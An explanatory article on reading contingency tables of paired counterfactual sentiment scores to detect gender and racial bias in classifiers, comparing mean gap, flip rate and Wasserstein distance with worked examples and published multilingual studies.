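# Confusion matrices of paired sentiment scores as evidence of group bias

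## Sentiment scores, paired sentences and the table that joins them

Sentiment analysis automatically scores a text by how positive or negative it is. Companies use it on product reviews and customer messages, and *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) also lists financial forecasting, hiring platforms and mental health diagnostics as uses. A classifier that scores a complaint as more negative because it mentions a woman, or a Korean, can distort any decision based on that score. Researchers test for this by giving the classifier pairs of sentences that are identical except for the word naming a social group, and comparing the two scores. They then count how often each combination of scores occurs and put the counts in a grid, or contingency table, which shows whether the classifier tends to score one group lower and by how many points. *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant,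 Lopez and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of these grids as coloured panels and calls them confusion matrices, a term usually used for a different kind of table.

### The five-point scale

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used classifiers that sort each text into one of five classes: very negative (1), negative (2), neutral (3), positive (4) and very positive (5). Their figures show these classes as --, -, 0, + and ++. The scheme is common in systems trained on online reviews because customers' ratings of one to five stars can serve as labels. The classifiers in *Bias Beyond English* learned from Amazon reviews in the language under test, with equal numbers of reviews at each rating.

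Because the output is a whole number, a group word that slightly shifts the classifier's internal estimate may leave the score unchanged. If the sentence was already near the boundary between two classes, the same shift can move the score by a full point. The scale is also ordinal, so its numbers rank the classes without guaranteeing equal steps between them, but averaging the scores treats the step from very negative to negative as equal to the step from neutral to positive.

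### Pairs that differ in one word

*The conversation with him was irritating* and *The conversation with her was irritating* form a counterfactual pair, two sentences that are identical except for the word naming a social group. Comparing their scores is a controlled experiment. A trained classifier of this kind always gives the same text the same score, so if the score changes when *him* becomes *her*, the change of word must be the cause. Ordinary reviews do not support that inference, because reviews that mention women may also differ from reviews that mention men in product, length, tone and the events they describe, any of which could lower the average score.

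The argument works only if the substitution changes little besides the group. In another example from *Bias Beyond English*, *boy* becomes *girl* rather than *woman*, which would also change the person's age, *lady*, which would also change the register, or *sister*, which would add a family relationship. Even so, the experiment isolates the effect of a word in a particular sentence and doesn't show how well that word represents the group.

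A single pair with unequal scores shows only that the word mattered in that one sentence. Kardkovács and colleagues still count a model as biased if it assigns different labels to the two sentences of a pair. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues require the scores to shift systematically over many pairs. Their standard is more useful here, because a classifier with five coarse classes can be expected to change the label of an occasional borderline sentence in either direction.

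Both standards assume that the group word should make no difference, which does not suit every task. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, mention the exception of hate speech classification, where the identity of the person described can properly change the answer. But it is reasonable to demand equal scores for a sentence about a conversation that somebody found irritating.

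### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

The test sentences derive from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) introduced in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*. The corpus contains 8,640 short English sentences, all generated from eleven templates, which are sentence frames with slots to fill. Seven templates have a slot for a person and a slot for an emotion word, as in *My daughter feels devastated*. The other four have only the slot for a person, as in *I saw this man in the market*.

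Sixty expressions fill that slot. Twenty are noun phrases in male and female pairs (*my son* and *my daughter*, *he* and *she*). The other forty are first names, ten each associated with African American women, African American men, European American women and European American men. Each of the seven emotional templates also has a slot for one of twenty emotion words, five each for anger, fear, joy and sadness, chosen from a thesaurus to cover varying intensities. Each emotional template therefore produces 1,200 sentences, and each of the others produces 60.

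Kiritchenko and Mohammad included the corpus as a second test set in SemEval-2018 Task 1, a competition to build systems that estimate the intensity of emotion in tweets. Fifty teams made 219 submissions across five tasks: anger, fear, joy, sadness and valence (how positive or negative the writer's state of mind is). The teams had to run their systems on the corpus without knowing its origin, and learned its purpose only after the competition had closed.

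For each submission, Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender and 144 for race. First names have no natural partners as *son* and *daughter* do, so for race they compared the average score over all the African American names with the average over all the European American names in the same template with the same emotion word. They then used a paired t-test, which checks whether an average difference is larger than chance variation would readily produce, to judge whether the submission favoured one group. They used a stricter significance threshold because they were running 438 tests.

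More than 75 per cent of the submissions gave consistently higher scores to one gender or one race. On valence, the task nearest to sentiment grading, 22 of 36 submissions scored the female sentences as more positive, 9 scored the male sentences as more positive, and 5 showed no significant difference. The results for race were more lopsided, with 29 of the 36 scoring sentences with European American names as more positive and only 4 scoring those with African American names as more positive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference in submissions with a significant result was no more than 0.03, although the largest difference for any single comparison reached 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left open how a small but consistent shift would affect a working application.

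The 2018 study used decimal scores, which do not fall into a small set of combinations, so a five-by-five grid did not suit them. Later researchers could use the grid because they ran the same kind of sentence through classifiers with five classes.

### Extension to Japanese, Chinese, German and Spanish

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues translated the templates with the help of native speakers and changed them where a literal translation would have sounded odd. For example, Chinese does not use reflexive pronouns as English does, so a template in which a person *found himself* in a situation became one in which the person *was* in it. The German templates needed agreement in gender and case, the Spanish ones needed agreement and idiomatic verbs, and the Japanese ones needed separate active and passive forms. The team reviewed 200 generated examples by hand in each language, corrected the templates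 and word lists, then repeated the whole procedure.

*Bias Beyond English* gives the sizes below under the heading of counterfactual pairs. The last column lists the minoritised groups in the race or immigration test.

| Language | Gender | Race or immigration | Groups in the race or immigration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 3,340 | 2,004 | Chinese, Korean, Okinawan, "foreign" |
| Chinese | 4,928 | none | none |
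| German | 3,200 | 5,236 | Jewish, Roma, Sinti, Arab, Muslim, Sorbian, Turkish, Polish, Syrian and others |
| Spanish | 4,240 | 6,360 | people with first names typical of migrants |
| English (2018 corpus) | 2,880 | 5,760 | people with African American first names |

The English row must count sentences, not pairs. Its two figures, 2,880 and 5,760, add up to the 8,640 sentences in the original corpus, and they match the number of sentences built from twenty noun phrases and forty names respectively. The 2,880 gender sentences make 1,440 pairs. If the other rows follow the same convention, every test in the table has half as many pairs as the heading suggests. The cross-lingual study, which reuses these sentences, reports three to five thousand pairs per language, so it evidently treats the figures as pairs.

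The researchers used outside sources to choose the groups. For German, they took Jewish, Roma, Sinti, Arab and Muslim people from a United Nations report on racism in Germany, then added the Sorbs, as an officially recognised minority, and large immigrant groups. The Japanese groups come from reference works on Japanese society. For Spanish, they used lists of first names that earlier social research had linked to migrants and non-migrants. They found no equivalent resource for Chinese, so the Chinese test covers only gender.

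In the German and Japanese race tests, usually only one sentence in each pair names a group. A sentence about a conversation with *that Korean person* is paired with one about *that person*, and the German *dem Türken* (the Turkish man) is paired with *ihm* (him). People seldom write *white person* or *straight person* except in particular settings, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wanted to keep such unusual wording out of the comparison. Gender pairs name both groups, because languages mark gender far more routinely.

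The corpus is still being extended and used. Vintar (2025) released a Slovenian version, *Slovenian Equity Evaluation Corpus EEC-SL 1.0*, also with 8,640 sentences, and chose its Slovenian and foreign names from the national statistical office's registry to match the country's population. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (Kumar, Urlana and colleagues, 2025) asked four small language models to rate the emotional intensity of the English sentences from 1 to 100. All four rated the sentences about women slightly higher, while the results for race differed between models. The one-variable design has also spread beyond sentiment analysis. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) applies it to descriptions of patients in pain, varying race and sex and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

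### The score gap and its mean

The 2023 studies call the two sides of a pair privileged and minoritised. In the gender tests, the privileged side is male and the minoritised side female. In the race tests, the privileged side is the unmarked person, or the person with a majority-group name, and the minoritised side is the member of a racial or immigrant minority. These labels describe social position outside the classifier. They do not imply that either side will score higher, and classifiers in these studies often score the male sentence lower.

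The score gap of a pair is the privileged sentence's predicted score minus the minoritised sentence's. If the privileged sentence, with the male word, scores 4 and the minoritised sentence, with the female word, scores 1, the gap is 3. On a five-point scale, the gap ranges from -4 to 4.

The mean gap is the average over all pairs. With *N* pairs, *R* for the score that the classifier predicts, *s*ᵢ for the *i*-th sentence, and *A* for the group word, which takes the value *a* for the privileged group and *b* for the minoritised group:

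$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[R(s_i \mid A=a) - R(s_i \mid A=b)\Big]$$

A result above zero means bias against the minoritised group, and one below zero means bias against the privileged group. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues take zero to mean no bias, but it only means no bias on average.

As a reference point, the cross-lingual study uses the 3 per cent from the 2018 competition, which is a mean gap of 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 5. A classifier produces this gap if it scores the minoritised sentence one point lower than its partner in twelve pairs out of a hundred and scores both sentences the same in the rest. The gap is also 0.12 if the classifier scores the minoritised sentence very negative and its partner very positive in three pairs out of a hundred, with no difference in the rest. Someone who relies on the classifier might well tolerate the first pattern but not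 the second.

Gaps in opposite directions also cancel in the average, which can make a system with larger gaps look fairer than one with smaller gaps. In the 2018 results for the anger task, 12 submissions showed no significant gender difference, yet their scores moved by about 0.04 on average when the gender word changed, upwards in some pairs and downwards in others. The scores of the 21 submissions that consistently rated the female sentences higher moved by less than half as much, 0.019 when the female sentence came out higher and 0.014 when it came out lower.

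The contingency table keeps the information that the average discards. It has a row for each possible score of the privileged sentence and a column for each possible score of the minoritised sentence. Each pair adds one to the cell where its two scores meet. The pair with scores 4 and 1 goes in the "positive" row and the "very negative" column. If the group word had no effect on the classifier's scores, every pair would fall on the diagonal, where the two scores are equal.

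### Two kinds of confusion matrix

In machine learning, a confusion matrix normally compares predictions with the truth. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.confusion_matrix*, in the widely used software library scikit-learn, puts the true classes in the rows and the predicted classes in the columns, so filling in the table requires knowing the correct answers. The tables of paired scores instead compare one prediction with another, without recording the correct answer for either.

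| | Ordinary confusion matrix | Table of paired scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | true label | predicted score, privileged sentence |
| Columns | predicted label | predicted score, minoritised sentence |
| One count | one text | one pair of sentences |
| Diagonal | correct predictions | equal predictions |

A confusion matrix of paired scores looks like an ordinary one, with the same five symbols along each side and the same diagonal, but its diagonal counts the pairs whose two scores agree. A reader used to the ordinary kind will mistake a strong diagonal for accuracy. A classifier that called every sentence neutral would put all its pairs in the central cell and look flawless, and so would one that graded both irritating conversations as very positive. If a researcher passes the privileged scores to the scikit-learn function in place of the true labels, it returns the table of paired scores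 without a warning, and an "accuracy" calculated from that table is only the share of pairs on the diagonal.

Descriptions of the corpus also conflict. Kardkovács and colleagues write that it comes with predetermined truth measures for each test case, whereas Kiritchenko and Mohammad, who built it, state that it has no gold intensity labels. They can both be partly right. According to *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), the construction of each sentence determines its emotion category, so a sentence containing *furious* counts as anger. But the construction doesn't determine whether that sentence should get a 1 or a 2 on the five-point scale.

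"Contingency table" is the more accurate name because it covers any grid that counts combinations of two classifications. An ordinary confusion matrix is one special case. In the cross-lingual study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use both terms for the same grids, "contingency table" mostly in the text and "confusion matrix" in the captions, where they also warn that the grids do not show the true sentiment scores.

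## How to read the table cell by cell

The ten sentence pairs below show how the table works. Each pair completes the template *The conversation with him/her was ...* with an emotion word from the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The scores are fictitious.

| Emotion word | Score with *him* | Score with *her* | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| annoying | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| gloomy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| irritating | 2 | 1 | 1 |
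| horrible | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| grim | 1 | 2 | -1 |
| serious | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| funny | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| great | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| amazing | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| wonderful | 5 | 5 | 0 |

### From ten pairs to a grid

With *him* in the rows and *her* in the columns, the *irritating* pair goes in the "negative" row and the "very negative" column. The *annoying* and *gloomy* pairs each scored 2 for both *him* and *her*, so they share a cell.

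| *him* (rows), *her* (columns) | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Negative | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Neutral | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positive | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Very positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Column total | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The six pairs on the diagonal, from top left to bottom right, got the same score with either pronoun. The other four pairs are discordant, meaning their two sentences got different scores. Three of them lie in the lower triangle, the cells below the diagonal, where the minoritised sentence scores lower. The fourth, the *grim* pair, lies in the upper triangle, where the privileged sentence scores lower.

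A pair's distance from the diagonal, counted in cells along its row or column, is the size of the shift in points. The *irritating* and *great* pairs are one cell away, and the *funny* pair is three cells away. The largest possible shift, four points, puts a pair in the bottom left corner if the privileged sentence is the very positive one, and in the top right corner if the minoritised sentence is.

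Shifts of the same size can have different consequences. The one-point drop in the *irritating* pair makes a complaint look worse, while the drop in the *great* pair still leaves a positive score. A drop from neutral to negative could cause an ordinary message to be read as a complaint. The starting score also limits how far the score can drop within a pair. The top row has no cells in the lower triangle because the partner of a sentence that scores 1 cannot score lower. Three quarters of the corpus's emotion words express anger, fear or sadness, so many pairs start near the lowest score.

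The row and column totals, called the margins, show how the classifier distributed its scores for *him* and for *her*. It scored two *him* sentences and three *her* sentences as very negative. The margins also show when a classifier puts nearly every sentence in one class, in which case its scores can differ little between two groups.

Young and Matthews (2026) encountered this problem in *EQUITRIAGE*, which tested how five language models sorted emergency patients into five levels of urgency. The 9,346 pairs of case descriptions differed only in the patient's gender and first name. When told to reason step by step, one model, Gemini-3-Flash, assigned 93 per cent of cases to the most urgent level. Its share of discordant pairs barely changed, from 11.7 to 11.6 per cent, and Young and Matthews warned against reading that as preserved fairness. A contingency table would have immediately shown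 that most cases fell in a single row and column.

### Checking which way the table runs

The lower triangle means bias against the minoritised group only in this layout. Plotting software may put the highest score at the top of the vertical axis, as on an ordinary graph, and some researchers may put the minoritised group in the rows. To check any layout, a reader can find the corner where the privileged sentence scores 5 and the minoritised sentence scores 1. The line of equal scores is the diagonal that misses this corner, and every pair on the corner's side of the line has a lower score for the minoritised group.

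| Layout | Corner with privileged 5, minoritised 1 | Line of equal scores |
|---|---|---|
| As above | bottom left | top left to bottom right |
| Groups swapped | top right | top left to bottom right |
| Order of rows reversed | top left | bottom left to top right |
| Order of columns reversed | bottom right | bottom left to top right |
| Both orders reversed | top right | top left to bottom right |

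Reversing one axis moves the diagonal, so the reader should notice it. Swapping the groups or reversing both axes is harder to notice, because the diagonal stays in place while the two triangles exchange meanings. The sign of an average difference also depends on which group's score is subtracted from the other's. Kiritchenko and Mohammad subtracted the male score from the female score, so a positive difference in their gender results means that the female sentence scored higher. The mean gap uses the opposite convention.

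A higher number may also mean a worse result. In the triage system that Young and Matthews used, level 1 is the most urgent and level 5 the least, so a woman who gets a higher number than an otherwise identical man gets lower priority. With men in the rows and women in the columns, that pair would fall in the upper triangle.

In sentiment analysis, a lower score does not always harm the person it concerns. Kiritchenko and Mohammad mention a customer support system that puts an angry man's call ahead of an equally angry woman's. In a queue that serves the angriest callers first, the group with the lower sentiment scores would get faster service. "Bias against the minoritised group" here means only that the group's sentences score lower, and whom this harms depends on the application.

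### The mean gap from the cells

To get the mean gap from the table, take each cell's row score minus its column score and multiply by the count in the cell. Then add up the results and divide by the number of pairs. With *n*ᵢⱼ for the count in row *i* and column *j*, and *N* for the number of pairs:

$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(i-j)\,n_{ij}$$

Pairs on the diagonal add nothing to the total because *i* and *j* are equal there. Among the ten pairs, *irritating* and *great* add 1 each, *funny* adds 3 and *grim* subtracts 1. The total is 4, so the mean gap is 0.4. Without the *funny* pair, the mean gap would be about 0.11.

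The row and column totals alone give the same mean gap. The average score is 3.0 with *him* and 2.6 with *her*, a difference of 0.4. Any rearrangement of the counts that keeps those totals therefore leaves the gap unchanged, however many pairs move off the diagonal.

### Three models with a mean gap of 0.12

Three hypothetical models are each tested on 1,000 pairs. Model A scores the minoritised sentence one point lower than the privileged sentence in 120 pairs. Model B gives the minoritised sentence a 1 and the privileged sentence a 5 in 30 pairs. Model C scores the minoritised sentence one point lower in 300 pairs and the privileged sentence one point lower in 180.

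| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs on the diagonal | 880 | 970 | 520 |
| Pairs in the lower triangle | 120, one step away | 30, in the corner | 300, one step away |
| Pairs in the upper triangle | 0 | 0 | 180, one step away |
| Sum of the gaps | 120 × 1 = 120 | 30 × 4 = 120 | 300 − 180 = 120 |
| Mean gap | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Suppose a company averages the sentiment of the reviews that mention each employee. If the models score these reviews as they scored the test pairs, all three lower the average for minoritised employees by 0.12, and the company has no reason to prefer one of them. The mean gap is a good summary for that use.

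The models have different effects when the company acts on individual messages. Suppose a manager follows up every review scored negative or very negative, and model A's drops are all from neutral to negative. The manager then follows up 120 reviews in a thousand that he would not have followed up if they had mentioned a privileged person. If he follows up only the very negative reviews, model A's bias does not affect which ones he follows up.

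Model B affects far fewer reviews, but it gives glowing praise the most negative score, so those reviews are affected wherever the manager sets the cut-off. A person checking the flagged reviews would probably notice such errors, but is unlikely to query a neutral review marked as slightly negative. Under model C, the score depends on the group word in almost half of all reviews. Some minoritised employees benefit, but that does not help those who don't.

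Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues distinguish two harms that fit this contrast. A system does representational harm when it systematically associates a group with negative sentiment, as models A and B do. It can do allocational harm, which concerns who receives what, if its predictions become less stable when a text mentions certain groups. Model C has both problems, but the mean gap reflects only the first. The researchers consider a consistent slight lowering of scores and an occasional flip from very positive to very negative to be different kinds of problem.

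They also analyse the variance of the gaps, which measures how widely the gaps spread around their mean. The variance is 0.11 for model A and 0.47 for both B and C. Variance depends on squared gaps, so 30 gaps of four points (30 × 16) add as much as 480 gaps of one point. Models B and C would look identical on a chart showing only the mean and variance.

### The 3 per cent band

In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues shade a band on their charts of the mean gap. The band corresponds to 3 per cent of the score range, or 0.12, which is the mean gap of all three models. They call this choice arbitrary because "no bias" means different things in different applications, and they warn that values inside the band may still be unacceptable.

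The 3 per cent in the 2018 competition described how far existing systems favoured one group. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not propose it as a tolerable amount. They also calculated it differently from the mean gap, which includes every pair and lets differences in opposite directions offset each other. They averaged the score differences separately for pairs in which the female sentence scored higher and pairs in which it scored lower, and left out pairs with equal scores.

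Kiritchenko and Mohammad's method cannot produce 3 per cent on a five-point scale, because the smallest gap in a discordant pair is one point, or 25 per cent of the range. It would give 25 per cent for model A and 100 per cent for model B. The band makes it easier to compare bars across charts, but it does not justify approving a model. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also note that their paired sentences differ in a single word, while a longer text may refer to a person's gender several times, which could make the effect larger.

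### What a flip rate leaves out

The flip rate is the number of discordant pairs, those off the diagonal, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 12 per cent for model A, 3 per cent for model B and 48 per cent for model C. It shows the instability of model C, which the mean gap does not, but it makes model B look the best of the three because it does not measure the size of a shift. It does not measure direction either, so model A's flip rate would be the same if its 120 drops were 120 rises.

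For yes-or-no decisions, the table has two rows and two columns. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses one to count job candidates by whether they make a shortlist before and after a change to their application. Its flip rate includes both the candidates who drop off the shortlist and those who join it. A separate signed average shows which way the scores moved.

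Other evaluations use only unsigned measures. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tested 18 language models that grade customer service staff from call transcripts. They changed details such as the employee's name, then measured how often a yes-or-no judgment flipped and how far scores moved on average, in either direction. The flip rates ran from 5.4 to 13.0 per cent. Neither measure shows which group got worse grades, though employees' pay and promotion can depend on them.

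The triage results show how much the direction can vary between models with similar flip rates. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped 12.0 per cent of the pairs and Mistral-Small-3.2 flipped 12.7 per cent. But DeepSeek-V3.1 assigned the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man. For Mistral-Small-3.2 the ratio was 0.92, which Young and Matthews could not distinguish from an even split.

Nemotron-3-Super had the same ratio of 0.92 and flipped 43.8 per cent of the pairs. It is a real example of the pattern in model C, with flips even more evenly balanced between the two directions. The share of patients it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 0.7 percentage points between women and men. An audit of those shares alone would have missed nearly all of its sensitivity to gender.

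In *Instability Floors*, a paper on language models that make clinical decisions, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out that a count of flips discards direction, while a test of direction can miss opposing effects that cancel across cases. The two triangles of the contingency table keep both kinds of information if the reader looks at them separately before subtracting one from the other.

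A flip rate also depends on how finely the model reports its answer. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) collects both a yes-or-no decision and a score for each job applicant, because a model may score groups differently while making the same decisions about them. Merging the five sentiment classes into two can hide differences in the same way. If "positive" and "very positive" become one class and everything else becomes the other, Model A's drops from neutral to negative no longer count as flips, and its flip rate falls from 12 per cent to zero.

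### What Wasserstein distance leaves out

Wasserstein distance compares the two groups' overall distributions of scores. It is the least amount of movement, in points per sentence, that would turn one distribution into the other. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simple formula for it on a ten-point survey scale. The version for five classes is

$$W_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\big|F_P(k)-F_M(k)\big|$$

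where *F*ₚ(*k*) is the share of privileged sentences that score *k* or lower and *F*ₘ(*k*) is the same share for minoritised sentences. Each *k* is a possible cut-off between bad and good scores. In model B, the minoritised share is 0.03 higher at each of the four cut-offs, which adds up to 0.12. If all of model A's drops run from neutral to negative, the shares differ at only one cut-off, by 0.12, and the distance is again 0.12.

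The formula uses only the margins, and models A and C can have exactly the same margins. Suppose that both models give the privileged sentences the same scores, that all their drops run from neutral to negative, and that model C's 180 rises run from negative to neutral. The counts could then look like this:

| Privileged score, minoritised score | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral | 230 | 50 |
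| Neutral, negative | 120 | 300 |
| Negative, neutral | 0 | 180 |
| Negative, negative | 250 | 70 |
| Other cells on the diagonal | 400 | 400 |

Both models score 350 privileged and 230 minoritised sentences as neutral, and 250 privileged and 370 minoritised sentences as negative. Any statistic calculated from the margins is therefore the same for both models, even though one changes its score in 120 pairs and the other in 480. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) reports the difference in means and the difference in spread alongside the distance, to show what caused a large value. These differences help to interpret the distance, but here they would also be identical for both models.

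If model C's rises went from positive to very positive instead, its distance would be 0.48, because the drops and rises would affect different cut-offs and would no longer cancel out. The distance is always at least the absolute value of the mean gap and at most the mean of the absolute gaps. It has no sign, so swapping the groups does not change it.

The Wasserstein distance suits the problem that Huang, Zhang and colleagues proposed it for in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019). They studied how the sentiment of a language model's text changes when a name, country or occupation in the prompt is changed. A model can continue each prompt in many ways, and no continuation of one prompt naturally pairs with a continuation of the other, so they had to compare distributions. They also wanted a result that did not depend on one cut-off for calling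 a text positive, since users may choose their own. For scores from 0 to 1, the Wasserstein distance is the difference in the share of texts called positive, averaged over all cut-offs.

A sentiment classifier, by contrast, gives each sentence one score, and each sentence has a known partner. One version of Huang and colleagues' measure calculates the distance for each pair of prompts and averages them. Applied to single scores, it becomes the average absolute gap, which is 0.48 for model C. Researchers lose the pairing only when they pool each group's scores before comparing them. Pooling remains common in the related field of comparing language models' survey answers with people's, where *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) calls comparing overall distributions the traditional approach.

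| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Variance of the gaps | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Average gap without sign | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Flip rate | 12% | 3% | 48% |
| Wasserstein distance, same margins for A and C | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A researcher without room for the full table could report nine counts, one for each gap from -4 to 4. These counts are enough to calculate every row above except the Wasserstein distance, and they distinguish all three models. They do not show where on the scale the shifts occur, which matters to anyone who uses a cut-off score to make decisions.

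### When evaluation methods disagree

Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, tested whether the choice of method affects which language model looks least biased. They ranked five models for gender and nationality bias using three methods. The first used multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. The second used a language model to judge the answers to loaded questions. In the third, they swapped names, gender words or nationalities in prompts, scored the sentiment of the resulting texts, and took the largest Wasserstein distance between any two groups' scores.

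The rankings differed by method. On gender, flan-t5-xl ranked first according to the judge and last according to the sentiment method. On nationality, llama-3-1-8b-instruct ranked last on the multiple-choice questions, second according to the judge and third on sentiment. Berrayana and colleagues suggest that this model lost marks because it gave cautious answers. One question describes a British friend who was rude to the guests at an event, then asks who is a rude guest. The model replied that the question could not be answered, and the benchmark counted that as wrong.

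This is good evidence that a ranking from one method may not hold under another, but it doesn't show that Wasserstein distance was at fault, because the methods differed in their prompts and definitions of bias as well as their statistics. The judge was also one of the five models in the ranking. The sentiment test had only about 300 prompts for 31 nationalities, about ten each, so the largest of the 465 distances between nationalities could easily be large by chance.

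Berrayana and colleagues used a judge that rated answers from 0 (extremely biased) to 10 (unbiased). In their example, one model has half its answers at 0 and half at 10, and another has every answer at 5, so both average 5. They counted the share of biased answers instead, to penalise the polarised model more heavily. But with their threshold of 6, this measure penalises the polarised model less, because only half of its answers count as biased, compared with all of the other model's.

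## What the published tables showed

The appendices to the two 2023 studies show 52 contingency tables, for up to six classifiers in each of five languages. The researchers discuss twelve of them in the text. The cells are coloured but contain no counts, and the mean gaps appear only in bar charts, so most of the published results are verbal descriptions of figures.

### Word counts against BERT

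In *Bias Beyond English*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues studied which biases a sentiment classifier inherits from a pre-trained language model, which learns the general patterns of a language from a large body of text before it is trained for a particular task. They used BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters in its basic version, and trained it further on Amazon reviews. Their baseline was a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, which learned from the reviews alone and used the words in each text but not their order. They also tested DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT.

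The team trained each classifier five times and took the majority vote, because results can vary between runs. They then compared the classifiers' scores for real reviews with the customers' star ratings. The table reports F1 scores, which account for both wrong and missed labels and reach 1 for a perfect classifier. Random guessing among five equally common ratings would score about 0.2.

| Language | Word counts | BERT | DistilBERT |
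|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Chinese | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| German | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Spanish | 0.48 | 0.61 | none |
| English | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The word-count classifiers were the most biased in every language, for both gender and race. The gender bias was often against men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suggest that a sentiment classifier may associate men with violence and aggression as well as with competence, so male words can lower a score.

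The contingency tables for race showed where these gaps came from. The Japanese baseline frequently changed a neutral score to very negative when the sentence named a minority, and those pairs fall in the neutral row and the left column. The German baseline changed scores from very positive to very negative, which puts those pairs in the bottom left corner.

BERT's shifts were smaller and more varied. In Japanese, they still lowered the minority sentences' scores on average. In German, the typical drop was from neutral to negative, and more pairs than before fell in the upper triangle, where they offset some of the drops when the scores are averaged. The mean gap therefore overstates the German improvement, and nobody can calculate by how much without the cell counts.

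The baseline's design may explain its repetitive errors, although the researchers don't discuss this. A linear word-count classifier adds up a weight for each word, so swapping one word for another changes the totals by roughly the same amount in every sentence. Sentences that are equally close to a boundary therefore change class together. BERT processes each word in context, so the same swap can have different effects in different sentences.

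Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that pre-training reduces bias overall, but their comparison supports only the claim that the BERT classifiers were less biased than the word-count ones. The two kinds also differ in design, and the word-count classifiers were much worse at grading reviews. The study did not include a BERT-style classifier trained on the reviews alone, which would have isolated the effect of pre-training.

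The study also found more bias in the other four languages than in English. That comparison is even weaker, because the tests use different sentences and groups, with first names in English and group names in German and Japanese. In the second study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues say they make very few cross-language comparisons because the pre-training text also differs between languages.

### Three ways to classify reviews in another language

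Many languages have too few labelled reviews to train a classifier well. A developer can instead take a model that has learned from text in many languages, train it on plentiful labelled English reviews and apply it to, say, Japanese. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer because the classifier has seen no labelled Japanese reviews. In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested whether this transfer introduces new biases.

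| Model | Label in the figures | Pre-training text | Reviews used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-language | mono-T | target language | 200,000 in the target language |
| Multilingual, local reviews | mono-XLT | many languages | 200,000 in the target language |
| Multilingual, English reviews | ZS-XLT | many languages | more than 2 million in English |

Developers seldom build the middle model, but the researchers included it to separate two possible sources of bias. If it is more biased than the single-language model, they attribute the increase to the multilingual pre-training. If the model with English reviews is more biased still, they attribute the further increase to those reviews.

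Each step changes more than one thing. The multilingual models have 179 million parameters instead of 110 million and about four times the vocabulary, and they were trained with a learning rate a hundred times as large. The English training set is in another language and is also about ten times the size of the local ones.

The accuracy figures are also incomplete. The model with English reviews has an F1 score of 0.69 on English reviews, which does not show how well it grades Japanese or German ones. The table has no scores for the multilingual models with local reviews. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues state only that all the models performed as well as those in earlier work.

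The results for the mean gaps were mixed. This table compares the two models a developer would realistically choose between, the single-language model and the multilingual model with English reviews.

| Language | Gender bias with the multilingual model | Racial or anti-immigrant bias with the multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | greater | about the same |
| Chinese | greater | not tested |
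| German | about the same | greater |
| Spanish | about the same | greater |
| English | greater | about the same |

Bias increased in five of the nine comparisons and stayed about the same in four. The abstract's statement that cross-lingual systems "usually" become more biased is based on that narrow majority. The race tests gave a more consistent result, as no model in the comparison had a mean gap against the privileged group, but the direction of the gap varied in the gender tests.

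Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had used grammar to predict the gender results. German and Spanish mark gender on articles and adjectives, while Japanese, Chinese and English do so much less or not at all. The team expected a multilingual model to add gender information to the second group of languages and dilute it in the first, and they report that the prediction held in all five. But they also describe the bias in German and Spanish as unchanged, with a slightly lower mean and a much wider interval, so only the increases in the other three languages give the prediction much support.

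### Japanese gender

The single-language Japanese model had a mean gap close to zero. Both multilingual models had a clear gap against men. On the chart, they differ mainly in the size of that gap, which was smaller for the model with English reviews.

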